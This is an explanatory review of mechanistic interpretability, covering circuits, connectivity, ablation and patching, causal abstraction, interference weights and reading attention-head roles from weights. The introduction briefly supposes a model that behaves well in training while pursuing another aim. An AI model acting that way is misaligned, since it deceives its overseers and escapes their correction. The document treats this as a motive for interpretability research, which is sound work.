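# Inferring what the parts of an AI system do from how they are connected

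## Components, connections and what counts as a function

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying what happens inside it. A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does well at its task. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses, so researchers have to reconstruct it. They usually divide the network into components and give each one a role. For example, one component might detect country names and another might copy them to where the answer goes. Much of the evidence for these roles comes from how the components are connected. Researchers look at what feeds into a component, where its output goes, and what the network can no longer do when they remove it.

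The approach is older than AI. Neuroscientists spent much of the twentieth century matching parts of the brain to functions. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) compares their methods with those AI researchers now use, and the two sets overlap heavily. In AI the motive is partly safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. It argues that safety measures aimed at outward behaviour are weak protection against subtler failures, such as a model that behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim.

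### A transformer as a graph

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which contains several attention heads and one MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, the plainest kind of neural network). Every head and every MLP block computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. For one token position, at a layer $l$ with $H$ heads, *From Concepts to Components* (2025) gives it as

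$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

where $r_{l-1}$ is the stream as it left the previous layer, $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$, and $m_l$ is the output of the MLP block. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the likeliest to come next.

Researchers say a component "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the stream by an input matrix, and "writes to" the stream when it adds the result of an output matrix to it.

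Because the residual stream is a sum, a contribution from layer 3 is still in it at layer 30 unless a component in between has cancelled it by writing its negative. So any component can influence any later one. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore treat the model as a directed acyclic graph. The nodes are components, and each edge is a possible path from one component's output to a later component's input. No chain of edges leads back to its start.

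Elhage and colleagues also showed how to put a weight on each edge. If component $i$ writes through the matrix $W_O^i$ and component $j$ reads through the matrix $W_I^j$, the product $W_I^j W_O^i$ is a "virtual weight" between them. When the product is close to zero, $j$ receives almost nothing of what $i$ writes. The virtual weight is exact only if nothing nonlinear acts on the stream between the two components. In typical transformers, a normalisation step rescales the vector before every read by an amount that depends on the input. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that virtual weights in these models hold only up to that rescaling.

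Attention heads are the components that move information from one token position to another. For illustration, suppose a model completes the prompt "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and that a single hypothetical "capital head" moves the necessary information from "France" to "is". Two matrices describe this head. The query-key matrix, $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines which positions the head attends to. It yields a score for the current position and every earlier one, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares of attention that sum to one. At "is", the capital head gives most of its attention to "France". The output-value matrix, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head writes by converting the vector at "France" into one that raises the logit of "Paris". Elhage and colleagues point out that attending and writing are separable. A head with the same query-key matrix and a different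 output-value matrix would still attend to "France" but might raise the logit of "French" instead.

An edge into a head can have different effects depending on which of the head's read pathways it feeds. Tan and colleagues distinguish three: the query (what the current position contributes to the score), the key (what the other position contributes) and the value (the content that the head copies). An earlier component that acts only on the query changes which positions the capital head attends to, but not the content it would copy from each one.

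MLP blocks consist of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the stream by its input weights, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds its output weights to the stream, scaled by that function's output. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads do too. Many researchers therefore study features instead of individual neurons or heads. Features are directions in the space of activations that each stand for one property. A network seems able to store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

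The nodes of the graph are partly the analyst's choice. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) uses individual attention heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes, but notes that one could also split an MLP block into neurons or merge a layer's heads into one node.

### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

"Connected" has several meanings. Neuroscientists have a standard division into three kinds of connectivity, which *Best of both worlds*, a review of brain stimulation and brain networks, credits to Karl Friston. Structural connectivity is anatomical, and *Connectivity Analysis in EEG Data* treats it as purely a matter of physical fibre pathways. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013) define the other two kinds in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*. Functional connectivity is statistical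 dependence between the activity of two systems, whatever its cause. Effective connectivity is the influence that one system exerts on another. It always has a direction and always rests on an explicit causal model.

Each kind of connectivity has a counterpart in a language model. Structural connectivity is the model's weights. Researchers with access to the model can read all of them, but nearly every component has some path to every later one. They therefore learn almost nothing from the existence of an edge and have to look at what the virtual weight contains. Functional connectivity is co-activation, which researchers measure by running the model on many texts, recording how active each component is, and computing which components' activity rises and falls together. To measure effective connectivity, they change the activity of one component and observe what happens to another.

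The analogy with neuroscience is weakest for effective connectivity. Friston and colleagues estimate it by fitting a model of hidden neural states to recordings, because they can't observe those states directly. In an artificial network, researchers can read any activation, overwrite it with any value and rerun the same input. Their experiments are therefore more like perfectly precise, reversible brain lesions than like inferences from brain scans.

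Functional connectivity is easy to mistake for effective connectivity. *On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI* explains that if one node drives a second and the second drives a third, all three become statistically dependent, so a sparse set of influences produces a dense set of correlations. Suppose an early MLP block responds to country names and feeds the capital head, which feeds a late neuron that responds to city names. All three will be active on the same texts, although the MLP block may affect the neuron only through the head. Two heads that both respond to country names will also correlate, even if neither influences the other. Timing is not enough to establish influence either. Neuroscientists use Granger causality to measure whether the past of one signal helps to predict the future of another, and Friston and colleagues still class it as functional connectivity. In a transformer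 the early layers always come first, so early activity will often predict late activity whether or not it contributes to it.

### Three claims about what a component does

The claim that a head "handles capitals" is also ambiguous. It may describe what activates the head, what the head changes downstream, or what it contributes to a task.

Researchers usually gather evidence about activation by collecting the texts on which a component is most active and looking for what those texts share. The capital head might attend to "France" in every prompt about capitals and just as strongly in prompts about French cooking, but nobody would notice this in a collection of only geography questions. Sharkey and colleagues describe a similar problem in an experiment on BERT, a language model from 2018. People who inspected such examples gave the same direction in the model markedly different meanings depending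 on which dataset the examples came from.

A component's downstream effects are a separate question. Multiplying the capital head's output by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it favours. If "Paris" ranks highest, the head's direct effect is to push the model towards "Paris". The head may also change what later components compute, and researchers have to intervene to measure this indirect effect. According to Sharkey and colleagues, a good description of a component covers both the causes and the effects of its activity.

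Even a description of that kind doesn't establish what the head contributes to the task. The capital head could be active on the right prompts and raise the right token but make no difference to the model's accuracy, because another head raises the same token. Or removing it could ruin the model's arithmetic and grammar as well as its answers about capitals, in which case "capital head" is the wrong name for it. The head's contribution matters most to anyone who hopes to predict or repair the model's behaviour, and it can't be deduced from when the head is active or which token it raises. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses about roles as conclusions.

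### Methods and criteria

Four methods supply most of the evidence.

A probe is a small model, often a linear one, that researchers train to predict a property from a network's internal activity. If a probe can recover "Paris" from the capital head's output, the information is present there, but later parts of the network may not use it.

**Ablating** a component means removing its contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average, or its value on some other input. If the model stops answering "Paris" when the capital head is ablated, the head made a difference to that answer.

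In **activation patching**, researchers run the model on two prompts, replace a component's activity on one prompt with its activity on the other, and measure the change in output. Suppose researchers insert the capital head's output from "The capital of Italy is" into the run on "The capital of France is". If the answer shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome", the head carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

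Attribution methods estimate how much each component contributed to an output, usually from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a component's activity changes. They score all components at once, but most assume that the network responds roughly linearly, and their estimates can be poor where it does not.

Patching misses what the two prompts have in common, a limitation that is easy to overlook. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate this with the same pair of countries. The swap shows what matters to the difference between "Rome" and "Paris", but not what both prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

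Researchers then judge the results by a few criteria. A component is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour suffers without it. Since the removal of almost anything does some damage, Li and Subramani compare the loss from ablating a chosen set of components $S$ with the loss from ablating a random set $R$ of the same size and mix of types:

$$\text{necessity}(S) = \frac{\text{accuracy without } R - \text{accuracy without } S}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}$$

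A component, or more often a group of them, is *sufficient* if it can produce the behaviour without the particular contribution of the rest. A component can easily be sufficient without being necessary. If two heads both deliver "Paris", either would do, so the model may not need either one in particular. A successful swap of activity, as He and colleagues observe, is evidence that changing a component is enough to change the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the behaviour could come about by another route.

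A circuit is a small subgraph of components and connections that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. *Faithfulness* measures how sufficient the circuit is for that behaviour. Researchers replace the activity of everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the output still matches that of the full model. A high score does not mean that every part of the circuit contributes to the behaviour, since the whole model, treated as its own circuit, would score perfectly.

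*Specificity* is the degree to which removing a component harms the behaviour assigned to it more than other behaviours. Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to region A impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to region B does the reverse. Li and Subramani ran a comparable test on five language models and six tasks. When they chose heads and MLP blocks by one attribution method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating the circuits of the other tasks; with another method the gap was 5.4 points. Most of those circuits had passed the test of necessity, so a component can evidently be necessary for a task without being very specific to it.

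### Systems of several agents

A multi-agent system, in which several language models work together by exchanging messages, is a graph of the same kind at a larger scale, with agents as nodes and messages as edges. The structural connectivity is the list of which agents may send messages to which. Two agents have functional connectivity if their outputs vary together, which may happen only because they run on the same model or received the same instructions. Suppose one agent looks up the capital of France and sends it to a second, which writes the reply to the user. To find the effective connectivity, researchers would block or alter the first agent's message and see whether the reply changes.

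Unlike a transformer's graph within one pass, a graph of agents can contain loops, because agents can answer each other. Treating each agent at each turn as a separate node removes the loops, since a message can only affect later turns. Edges between agents also carry readable text rather than the vectors passed inside a model. This makes the messages far easier to inspect, although a message may not reveal how the sending agent produced it.

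### Why infer roles from connections

Even when researchers can intervene on any component, inferring roles from wiring or position is useful because testing every component can take too many experiments. The models that Li and Subramani studied are small, with a few billion weights at most, and their 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks are few enough to ablate one at a time. But the same models have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons, and activation patching takes a separate run of the model for each component on each prompt. For the model with the most neurons, a thousand prompts would take about 350 million runs, and the result would cover only one task.

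Connections are worse. A model with 1,188 heads and MLP blocks has nearly 700,000 pairs in which one component comes before the other, and a graph with neurons as its nodes can exceed billions of edges even for a fairly small model, according to Tan and colleagues. Nor can researchers always test the edges one at a time and add up the results. Where two edges enter the same component and carry small changes $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$, Tan and colleagues show that the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by approximately

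$$\Delta m_1^\top Q \, \Delta m_2$$

where $Q$ describes how the downstream response curves (the matrix of its second derivatives). Whenever this term is not zero, the importance of one connection depends on what is arriving through the other.

Attribution reduces the number of runs to a handful per prompt, but it is less reliable. The two attribution methods that Li and Subramani compared gave component scores that correlated at only 0.36 on the same example. Researchers are therefore interested in evidence that is available as soon as a model exists, or that they can collect in a single pass over a body of text. If a component's weights, its co-activation with others or its place in the network predicted its role even moderately well, researchers could limit their interventions to a short list of candidates.

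## What theory says connections can determine

The connections of an artificial network determine the behaviour of the whole network, since anyone who has all the weights can run it on any input. But someone with a complete and accurate wiring diagram can still be unable to tell what a particular part does, or can draw the wrong conclusion about it. Most of the reasons can be seen in networks of three or four neurons.

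### Different weights, same function

Many networks use the ReLU function, under which a neuron outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Take a ReLU neuron with an input weight of 2, a bias of −1 and an output weight of 0.5. On an input of 3 its activity is 5, so it contributes 2.5 to the next layer. Now multiply the input weight and the bias by 10 and divide the output weight by 10. The activity rises to 50, but the contribution is still 2.5. The same holds for every input $x$ and every positive factor $c$, because

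$$\frac{a}{c}\,\text{ReLU}(c\,w x + c\,b) = a\,\text{ReLU}(w x + b)$$

where $w$ is the input weight, $b$ the bias and $a$ the output weight. A researcher who ranked neurons by input weight would promote this one tenfold for no reason, and one who ranked them by output weight would demote it. Raw activity is no better. The neuron's contribution, activity times output weight, does survive the rescaling. Virtual weights don't: the one into the neuron grows by a factor of 10 and the one out of it shrinks by the same factor.

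An attention head's weights can vary even more freely without changing what the head computes. If $M$ is any invertible matrix, replacing $W_Q$ with $M W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(M^{-1})^\top W_K$ leaves a plain head's query-key matrix and attention scores unchanged. The individual numbers in a head's query and key vectors therefore have no meaning by themselves, which is a good reason to describe heads by their matrix products.

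Reordering the neurons in a layer also leaves the network's function unchanged, as long as each neuron keeps its input and output weights. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings. This is harmless within a single model, but neuron 7 in one model may have nothing in common with neuron 7 in a separately trained copy. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, avoid the problem by treating each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its input and output weights. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the set of points. For a linear network, they note, the geometry of these weights fully specifies how the network turns inputs into outputs. Inferring a network's function from its weights becomes difficult when the network is nonlinear.

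### Connections that cancel or carry nothing

Suppose $x$ feeds $y$ directly with weight 1, and also feeds $z$ with weight 2, while $z$ feeds $y$ with weight −0.5. If all three are linear, then

$$y = x + (-0.5)(2x) = 0$$

The two strongest connections in this network both start at $x$, but $x$ has no effect on $y$ because its direct effect and its effect through $z$ cancel. An ablation's result therefore depends on which part the researcher removes. Removing $x$ leaves $y$ unchanged, while removing $z$ makes $y$ equal to $x$. If $z$ is a ReLU neuron, the effects cancel only for positive inputs. At $x = -3$, for example, $z$ outputs 0 and $y$ is −3.

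Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, uses nearly the same example to explain an assumption statisticians make when they infer causal graphs from data, that no effects cancel exactly. (They call this "faithfulness", which is unrelated to the faithfulness of a circuit.) Without the assumption, someone who observed the three variables would find $x$ and $y$ independent and might settle on a simpler graph, in which $x$ and $y$ both feed $z$ and have no link to each other. The usual defence is that exact cancellation would require an infinitely unlikely coincidence of weights. But Beretta points to later work showing that near-cancellation is enough to mislead a statistical test on a limited amount of data. In trained networks, exact cancellation also may not be a coincidence, because training adjusts all the weights together.

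Near-cancellation occurs in trained transformers. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer model small enough for them to write out every virtual weight between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. One feature activates strongly only on line breaks, mostly in computer code. Its largest positive direct weights come from position (how far into the text a token is), so someone reading the weights would guess that it tracks position. But position also reaches the feature through attention, with the opposite sign. Across 271 stretches of text, the two inputs cancelled almost one for one (a regression slope of −0.993), and their sum never exceeded about 30% of what the feature needed to activate. The direct weight from the line-break token was weakly positive and easy to overlook.

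A connection can also be strong but idle. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x - 5)$ and passes the result on with weight 100. If $x$ stays between 0 and 1 on all the data, the neuron never activates, so changing the weight to −100 would make no difference. At $x = 6$, the same connection delivers 100. Turner and colleagues note that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, many virtual weights connect features that were never active together over millions of tokens. A weight therefore describes what a component would do if its source were active, and only data can show whether the source is active. The choice of data matters for safety because a connection that is idle on ordinary text may be active on text written by an attacker.

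### Interference weights

Superposition creates connections that no part of the task calls for. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study this in a network that has to squeeze a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction assigned to one feature, and $W^\top W$ holds the virtual weights from each feature to itself and to every other feature. Since the model only has to reproduce its input, $W^\top W$ would ideally connect each feature to itself with weight 1 and to the others with weight 0.

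Five features cannot all have perpendicular directions in two dimensions. Training can arrange them as a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, the virtual weight between two features is the cosine of the angle between them. Each feature then has a weight of 1 to itself, about 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 to each of the other two. The 20 weights between different features arise because five features share two dimensions, and Olah and colleagues call such connections interference weights.

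This works as long as few features are active at once. If every bias is −0.31 and one feature is active with strength 1, that feature's output is 0.69, its neighbours' outputs are zero, and the ReLU removes the negative values. But when both neighbours of an inactive feature are active, that feature receives 0.62 and its output is 0.31 when it should be zero. If such combinations are rare in the data, the network's average error is lower than if it dropped some of the features.

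Interference weights can be large. Two features that share a single dimension will point in opposite directions, and the weight between them is then −1, as large in magnitude as the real weights. Olah and colleagues also trained a network to compute something more complicated than a copy of its input, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Its real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could have separated them.

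There are two proposed ways to define the difference between real weights and interference. One compares the observed weights with those the network would have if its features did not have to share dimensions. The other removes a single weight and checks whether the network's loss (its error on the training task) gets worse. If it doesn't, the weight was interference. The definitions can disagree, and both require a lot of computation because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features have a hundred trillion pairs. Training a second copy of the network may also help distinguish the two kinds of weight. In the simplest of these toy models, real weights were positive in both copies, while interference weights were independent between copies.

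The 2025 note is informal and presents its claims as tentative. The follow-up gives firmer evidence that the phenomenon is real. In the one-layer model that Turner and colleagues trained, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" points to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so any effect the weight has makes the prediction worse. Because tokens and outputs are the model's own units, this result can't be explained by the researchers having extracted the wrong features.

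Interference weights are still real connections, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think it likely that alignment work can mostly ignore interference weights, but say they are not fully convinced. Full confidence seems hard to justify until someone has separated interference weights from the other weights in a large model.

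### Counting the explanations of a small network

A circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour perfectly might still be one of many that do. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then ran every possible subnetwork on its own, which was feasible because the network was so small.

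They found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error, then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. A reading was acceptable if the gates agreed with the neurons' activity at every step. The circuits averaged 536 acceptable readings each, or about 45,500 in all.

That total somewhat overstates the number of meaningfully different readings. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of a single circuit in another XOR network, and some of them barely differ. In one pair, the same neuron is either an OR gate or a plain copy of its first input. Those two gates disagree only when the first input is off and the second is on. That never happens in this circuit, because the first input is NAND ("not both"), the second is NOR ("neither"), and NAND is on whenever NOR is. Other readings differ in substance. If the analyst sets the boundary between "off" and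 "on" at 0.99 instead of 0.78, the same neuron computes XOR by itself.

The problem got worse as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because it left less spare capacity. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to learn many things. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Those layers were still tiny, though. Nobody can enumerate the subnetworks of a language model, so other measurements would have to show whether competing circuits are common in one.

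### Causal abstraction

A stricter approach is to start with an algorithm and test whether the network implements it. **Causal abstraction** formalizes this idea. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activity in the network.

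XOR again makes a good example. One algorithm computes $V$ ("at least one input is true") and $U$ ("both are true"), and then outputs "$V$ and not $U$". Run it on the inputs (0, 0) but insert the value of $V$ from a run on (1, 0). The output changes from 0 to 1. If some group of neurons $H$ really holds $V$, copying their activity from the second run into the first should change the network's output in the same way. This is activation patching with a prediction attached. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of input pairs for which the prediction comes true:

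$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,\,s\,\in X} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{Net}_{H \leftarrow H(s)}(b) = \text{Alg}_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $b$ is the input of the run that receives the copied value, $s$ is the input of the run that supplies it, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The stricter test did not produce a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on their first XOR network. Both passed, and the search found 159 ways of assigning variables to neurons that scored perfectly. When they repeated the search on many networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect assignment.

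These searches matched variables to whole neurons. Since a network may spread a variable over many neurons, researchers often first transform a layer's activity with an invertible function called the alignment map. They then swap some of the transformed coordinates between two runs, undo the transformation and let the network continue. The established method, distributed alignment search, trains the map to maximize IIA but allows it only to rotate or reflect the activity. The definition of causal abstraction does not require that restriction.

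Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without it the test is empty. Their theorem says that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, on five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart;
- every layer has some pattern of activity that would produce each output;
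- the network has room to carry out the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network gives the right answers.

Roughly, if every input produces a different pattern of activity in a layer, a flexible enough map can do the computing itself. It can identify the input from that pattern, work out what the algorithm would output after the swap, and choose activity that makes the rest of the network produce that output. Sutter and colleagues call their construction an extreme form of overfitting.

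The theorem proves only that such maps exist, which may not matter in practice, so the researchers also trained some. The task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, IIA reached 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This result is more troubling than the theorem, which assumes a network that can do the task.

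The flexible maps also removed evidence about where the algorithm's variables were located. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps had found these variables much more easily in the early layers than in the third. Nonlinear maps found them about equally well in every layer.

### Narrowing the choice

The obvious remedy is to restrict the map, for example by requiring it to be linear. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues followed through training, which has 410 million weights, linear maps came close to a perfect score only as the model learned the task. A meaningful test should behave this way, but they admit that they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument for linear maps. A linear map will also miss any variable that the network stores nonlinearly. They advise choosing the kind of map case by case.

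Testing on new inputs helps only if they differ from the training inputs in the right way. The nonlinear maps did well on new sentences with names from the training set, but IIA collapsed when the names were also new. A map that has captured how a network keeps track of names should work for any names, so testing on unfamiliar names seems a better check than the score itself.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and predict the same results, and an explanation that lets people predict and control a model may be good enough. I think the answer depends on what the rival explanations disagree about. The choice between two rescaled versions of a network doesn't matter, because they agree on every output. It does matter when two circuits share few neurons, because the choice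 determines where a researcher would monitor or repair the behaviour. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't resolve this, since Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity failed to single out one explanation. They also ask why one extra node should disqualify a rival.

Neuroscientists have a related problem, usually with less information. A wiring diagram of a brain may show which neurons connect but not how much input each one needs before it responds. Suppose a neuron's activity is $\max(0, x - \theta)$, where $x$ is its input and $\theta$ is an unknown threshold. One recording in which the neuron is active gives $\theta$ exactly, while a recording in which it is silent shows only that $\theta$ is at least $x$. Activity data can therefore remove some of the ambiguity that wiring leaves, depending on which neurons respond during the recording.

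Biswas and Fitzgerald (2020), in *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks*, infer wiring from activity, but their way of handling ambiguity also applies to inferring activity from wiring. In their simplest case, a neuron computes $y = \max(0, w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)$ and responds with 1 to the inputs (1, 1) and with 0 to (1, −1). If the neuron were linear, both weights would have to be exactly ½. With the threshold, the second response requires only that $w_1 - w_2$ is zero or less, so infinitely many pairs of weights fit. But $w_1 + w_2$ must still equal 1, so $w_2$ is at least ½ in every pair that fits. The second connection must therefore exist and be excitatory, while the first could be positive, negative or absent.

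Biswas and Fitzgerald predict a connection only when it is present in every solution. Applying the same rule to circuits would make claims about them much safer. A neuron that belongs to all 85 of the circuits that compute XOR can be called necessary, because no subnetwork without it computes XOR. If it belongs to only 40 of them, it can only be called part of one sufficient mechanism. The same limit would apply to a component of a language model that has a backup.

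## Reading a component's role from its weights

Researchers can examine a weight matrix without running the model, but they need a way to interpret its numbers. The most common is vocabulary projection, in which they multiply the direction a component writes by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens the component directly promotes. They can similarly compare a component's input weights with each token's embedding, the vector with which the token enters the stream. The tokens whose embeddings best match those weights should activate the component.

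### Attention heads as tables of token pairs

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, used vocabulary projection to survey every attention head in a model. Their method, MAPS, multiplies three matrices for each head:

$$M = E \, W_{VO} \, U$$

$E$ has one row for each token's embedding, $W_{VO}$ is the head's output-value matrix (written $VO$ instead of $OV$ because the vectors are rows), and $U$ is the unembedding matrix. The product $E W_{VO} U$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row "France" and column "Paris" is roughly how much the head would add to the logit of "Paris" if it gave all its attention to the token "France".

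This is only an approximation, because a head in the middle of the model never receives a bare embedding; earlier layers have already added to the residual stream. Elhelo and Geva partly account for this by passing the embeddings through the model's first MLP block before multiplying. They skip this step for heads in the first layer, which come before that block, and for the largest model they studied, which gave better results without it.

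A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives $M$ 2.5 billion entries, far too many to inspect. MAPS therefore starts from a relation, such as country to capital, and a list $D_R$ of token pairs $(s, t)$ that express it. The relation score is the share of pairs in which the target $t$ is among the $k$ highest entries in the row for the source $s$:

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbb{1}\big[t \in \text{top-}k(m_s)\big]$$

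For most relations, $k$ is 10, or 25 for the Llama-3.1 models, whose larger vocabulary has more ways of writing the same word.

Suppose the list has four pairs, and a head's table ranks "Paris" 1st in the row for "France", "Cairo" 4th in the row for "Egypt", "Santiago" 9th in the row for "Chile" and "Sofia" 60th in the row for "Bulgaria". With $k = 10$, three of the four capitals rank in the top $k$, so the head scores 0.75. Reversing the signs in $M$ and repeating the count gives a suppression score, which identifies heads that push the right capital down.

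Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%, which is a lenient threshold. Their list for the Pythia models has 32 country-capital pairs, so a head qualifies even if it ranks the capital only tenth for five countries and nowhere near the top for the other 27. But chance rarely produces a score that high. When Elhelo and Geva replaced the heads' matrices with random ones with the same mean and spread, none of the random matrices passed in five of the six models. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 passed, compared with 250 of the real heads.

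A bigger weakness is that the score depends only on rank. Dividing every entry of $W_{VO}$ by 1,000 would leave $\phi_R$ unchanged, although the head would then contribute almost nothing. A perfect relation score shows the direction of a head's effect, but estimating the size of that effect requires other evidence.

### Do the labels predict anything?

Elhelo and Geva tested the scores on 20 relations and six models. The relations include facts, grammar, translation and simple operations on text, such as giving a word's first letter.

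Their first test compared the scores with each head's output when the model runs. They gave each model prompts like "This is a document about England", projected every head's output at the last token onto the vocabulary, and checked whether "London" was in the top $k$. Repeating this for all the pairs gave each head a second score, based on its behaviour. In Llama-3.1 8B, the two scores correlated at 0.71 or more for 16 of 19 relations when the researchers made each head attend only to the last token. The correlation was 0.85 for country to capital, 0.67 for a word's last letter, 0.46 for product to company, and 0.44 for a worker's place of work. Some of the weak results may be due to a lack of variation in the scores, since no head in that model scored above 0.18 on product to company or 0.10 on place of work.

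In the second test, Elhelo and Geva removed heads by setting their outputs to zero at the last position of the prompt. They removed the heads with the highest relation scores, measured accuracy on a task that needs the relation, and compared the result with removing equal numbers of random heads. They also measured how removing the relation's heads affected control tasks, choosing tasks that the model did about as well and that involved few of the same heads. The table gives results for Pythia 12B, a model with 12 billion weights.

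| Relation | Accuracy before | Random heads removed | Relation's heads removed | Control tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Country to language | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.90, 0.88 |
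| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.92, 0.63 |

The first row is among the cleanest results in this field. The heads were collectively necessary for naming capitals, and removing them did not harm the control tasks. The last row is much less clean, because removing the heads for comparatives ("big" to "bigger") also lowered accuracy on the control tasks by 29 points. General damage probably doesn't explain all of this, since removing the same number of random heads lowered accuracy on comparatives by only 9 points. Some of the heads seem to be necessary for other tasks too.

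These results support the ranking of heads more than the 15% label. The researchers removed heads with any score above zero, up to a limit of 150 in Pythia 12B. For capitals they removed 75, although only 31 pass the 15% threshold. The test also doesn't show what any one of the 75 does.

The Llama-3.1 models gave more mixed results. In the 8B model, removing 19 heads reduced accuracy on capitals from 0.89 to 0.22. But removing 35 heads for pronouns made no difference, and accuracy on English-to-Spanish translation rose from 0.94 to 0.97 after 54 heads were removed. Either other components can do these jobs, or the heads have weights that suit a job they don't normally do.

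The same uncertainty applies to the heads that MAPS discovers. In two small GPT-2 models, it correctly labelled the heads that earlier studies had identified as copying names or supplying capitals, and added 25 more in one model and 46 in the other. Elhelo and Geva suggest that the extra heads may become active in related tasks that nobody has studied, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the heads' weights.

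A list of relations will also miss any that its compilers didn't think of. To find other roles, Elhelo and Geva took the 30 tokens whose embeddings each head stretches most, listed the head's top five outputs for each token, and used GPT-4o to look for a pattern. It described one for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. One head, for example, maps "day" to "month", "month" to "year" and "year" to "decade". Human judges found that GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed 80% of the time.

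### Attention, context and longer phrases

MAPS describes what a head would write about a token if it attended to that token. Whether it does attend depends on the query-key matrix, which MAPS leaves out. Researchers can make a similar table for that matrix, with a raw attention score for every pair of tokens, but the softmax makes each token's share of attention depend on the rest of the prompt. If "France" has a raw score of 2 and the only other token scores 0, "France" receives 88% of the attention. Adding a third token with a score of 4 reduces the share for "France" to 12%, although no weight has changed.

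Context can also change what the head reads. When Elhelo and Geva let the heads in Llama-3.1 8B attend normally, the correlation for a word's last letter dropped from 0.67 to 0.36, while the one for capitals stayed at 0.85. The drops were often larger in Pythia 12B, where the correlation for copying fell from 0.89 to 0.60. A score from weights is therefore more reliable for some relations than for others, and it isn't possible to tell which from the score alone.

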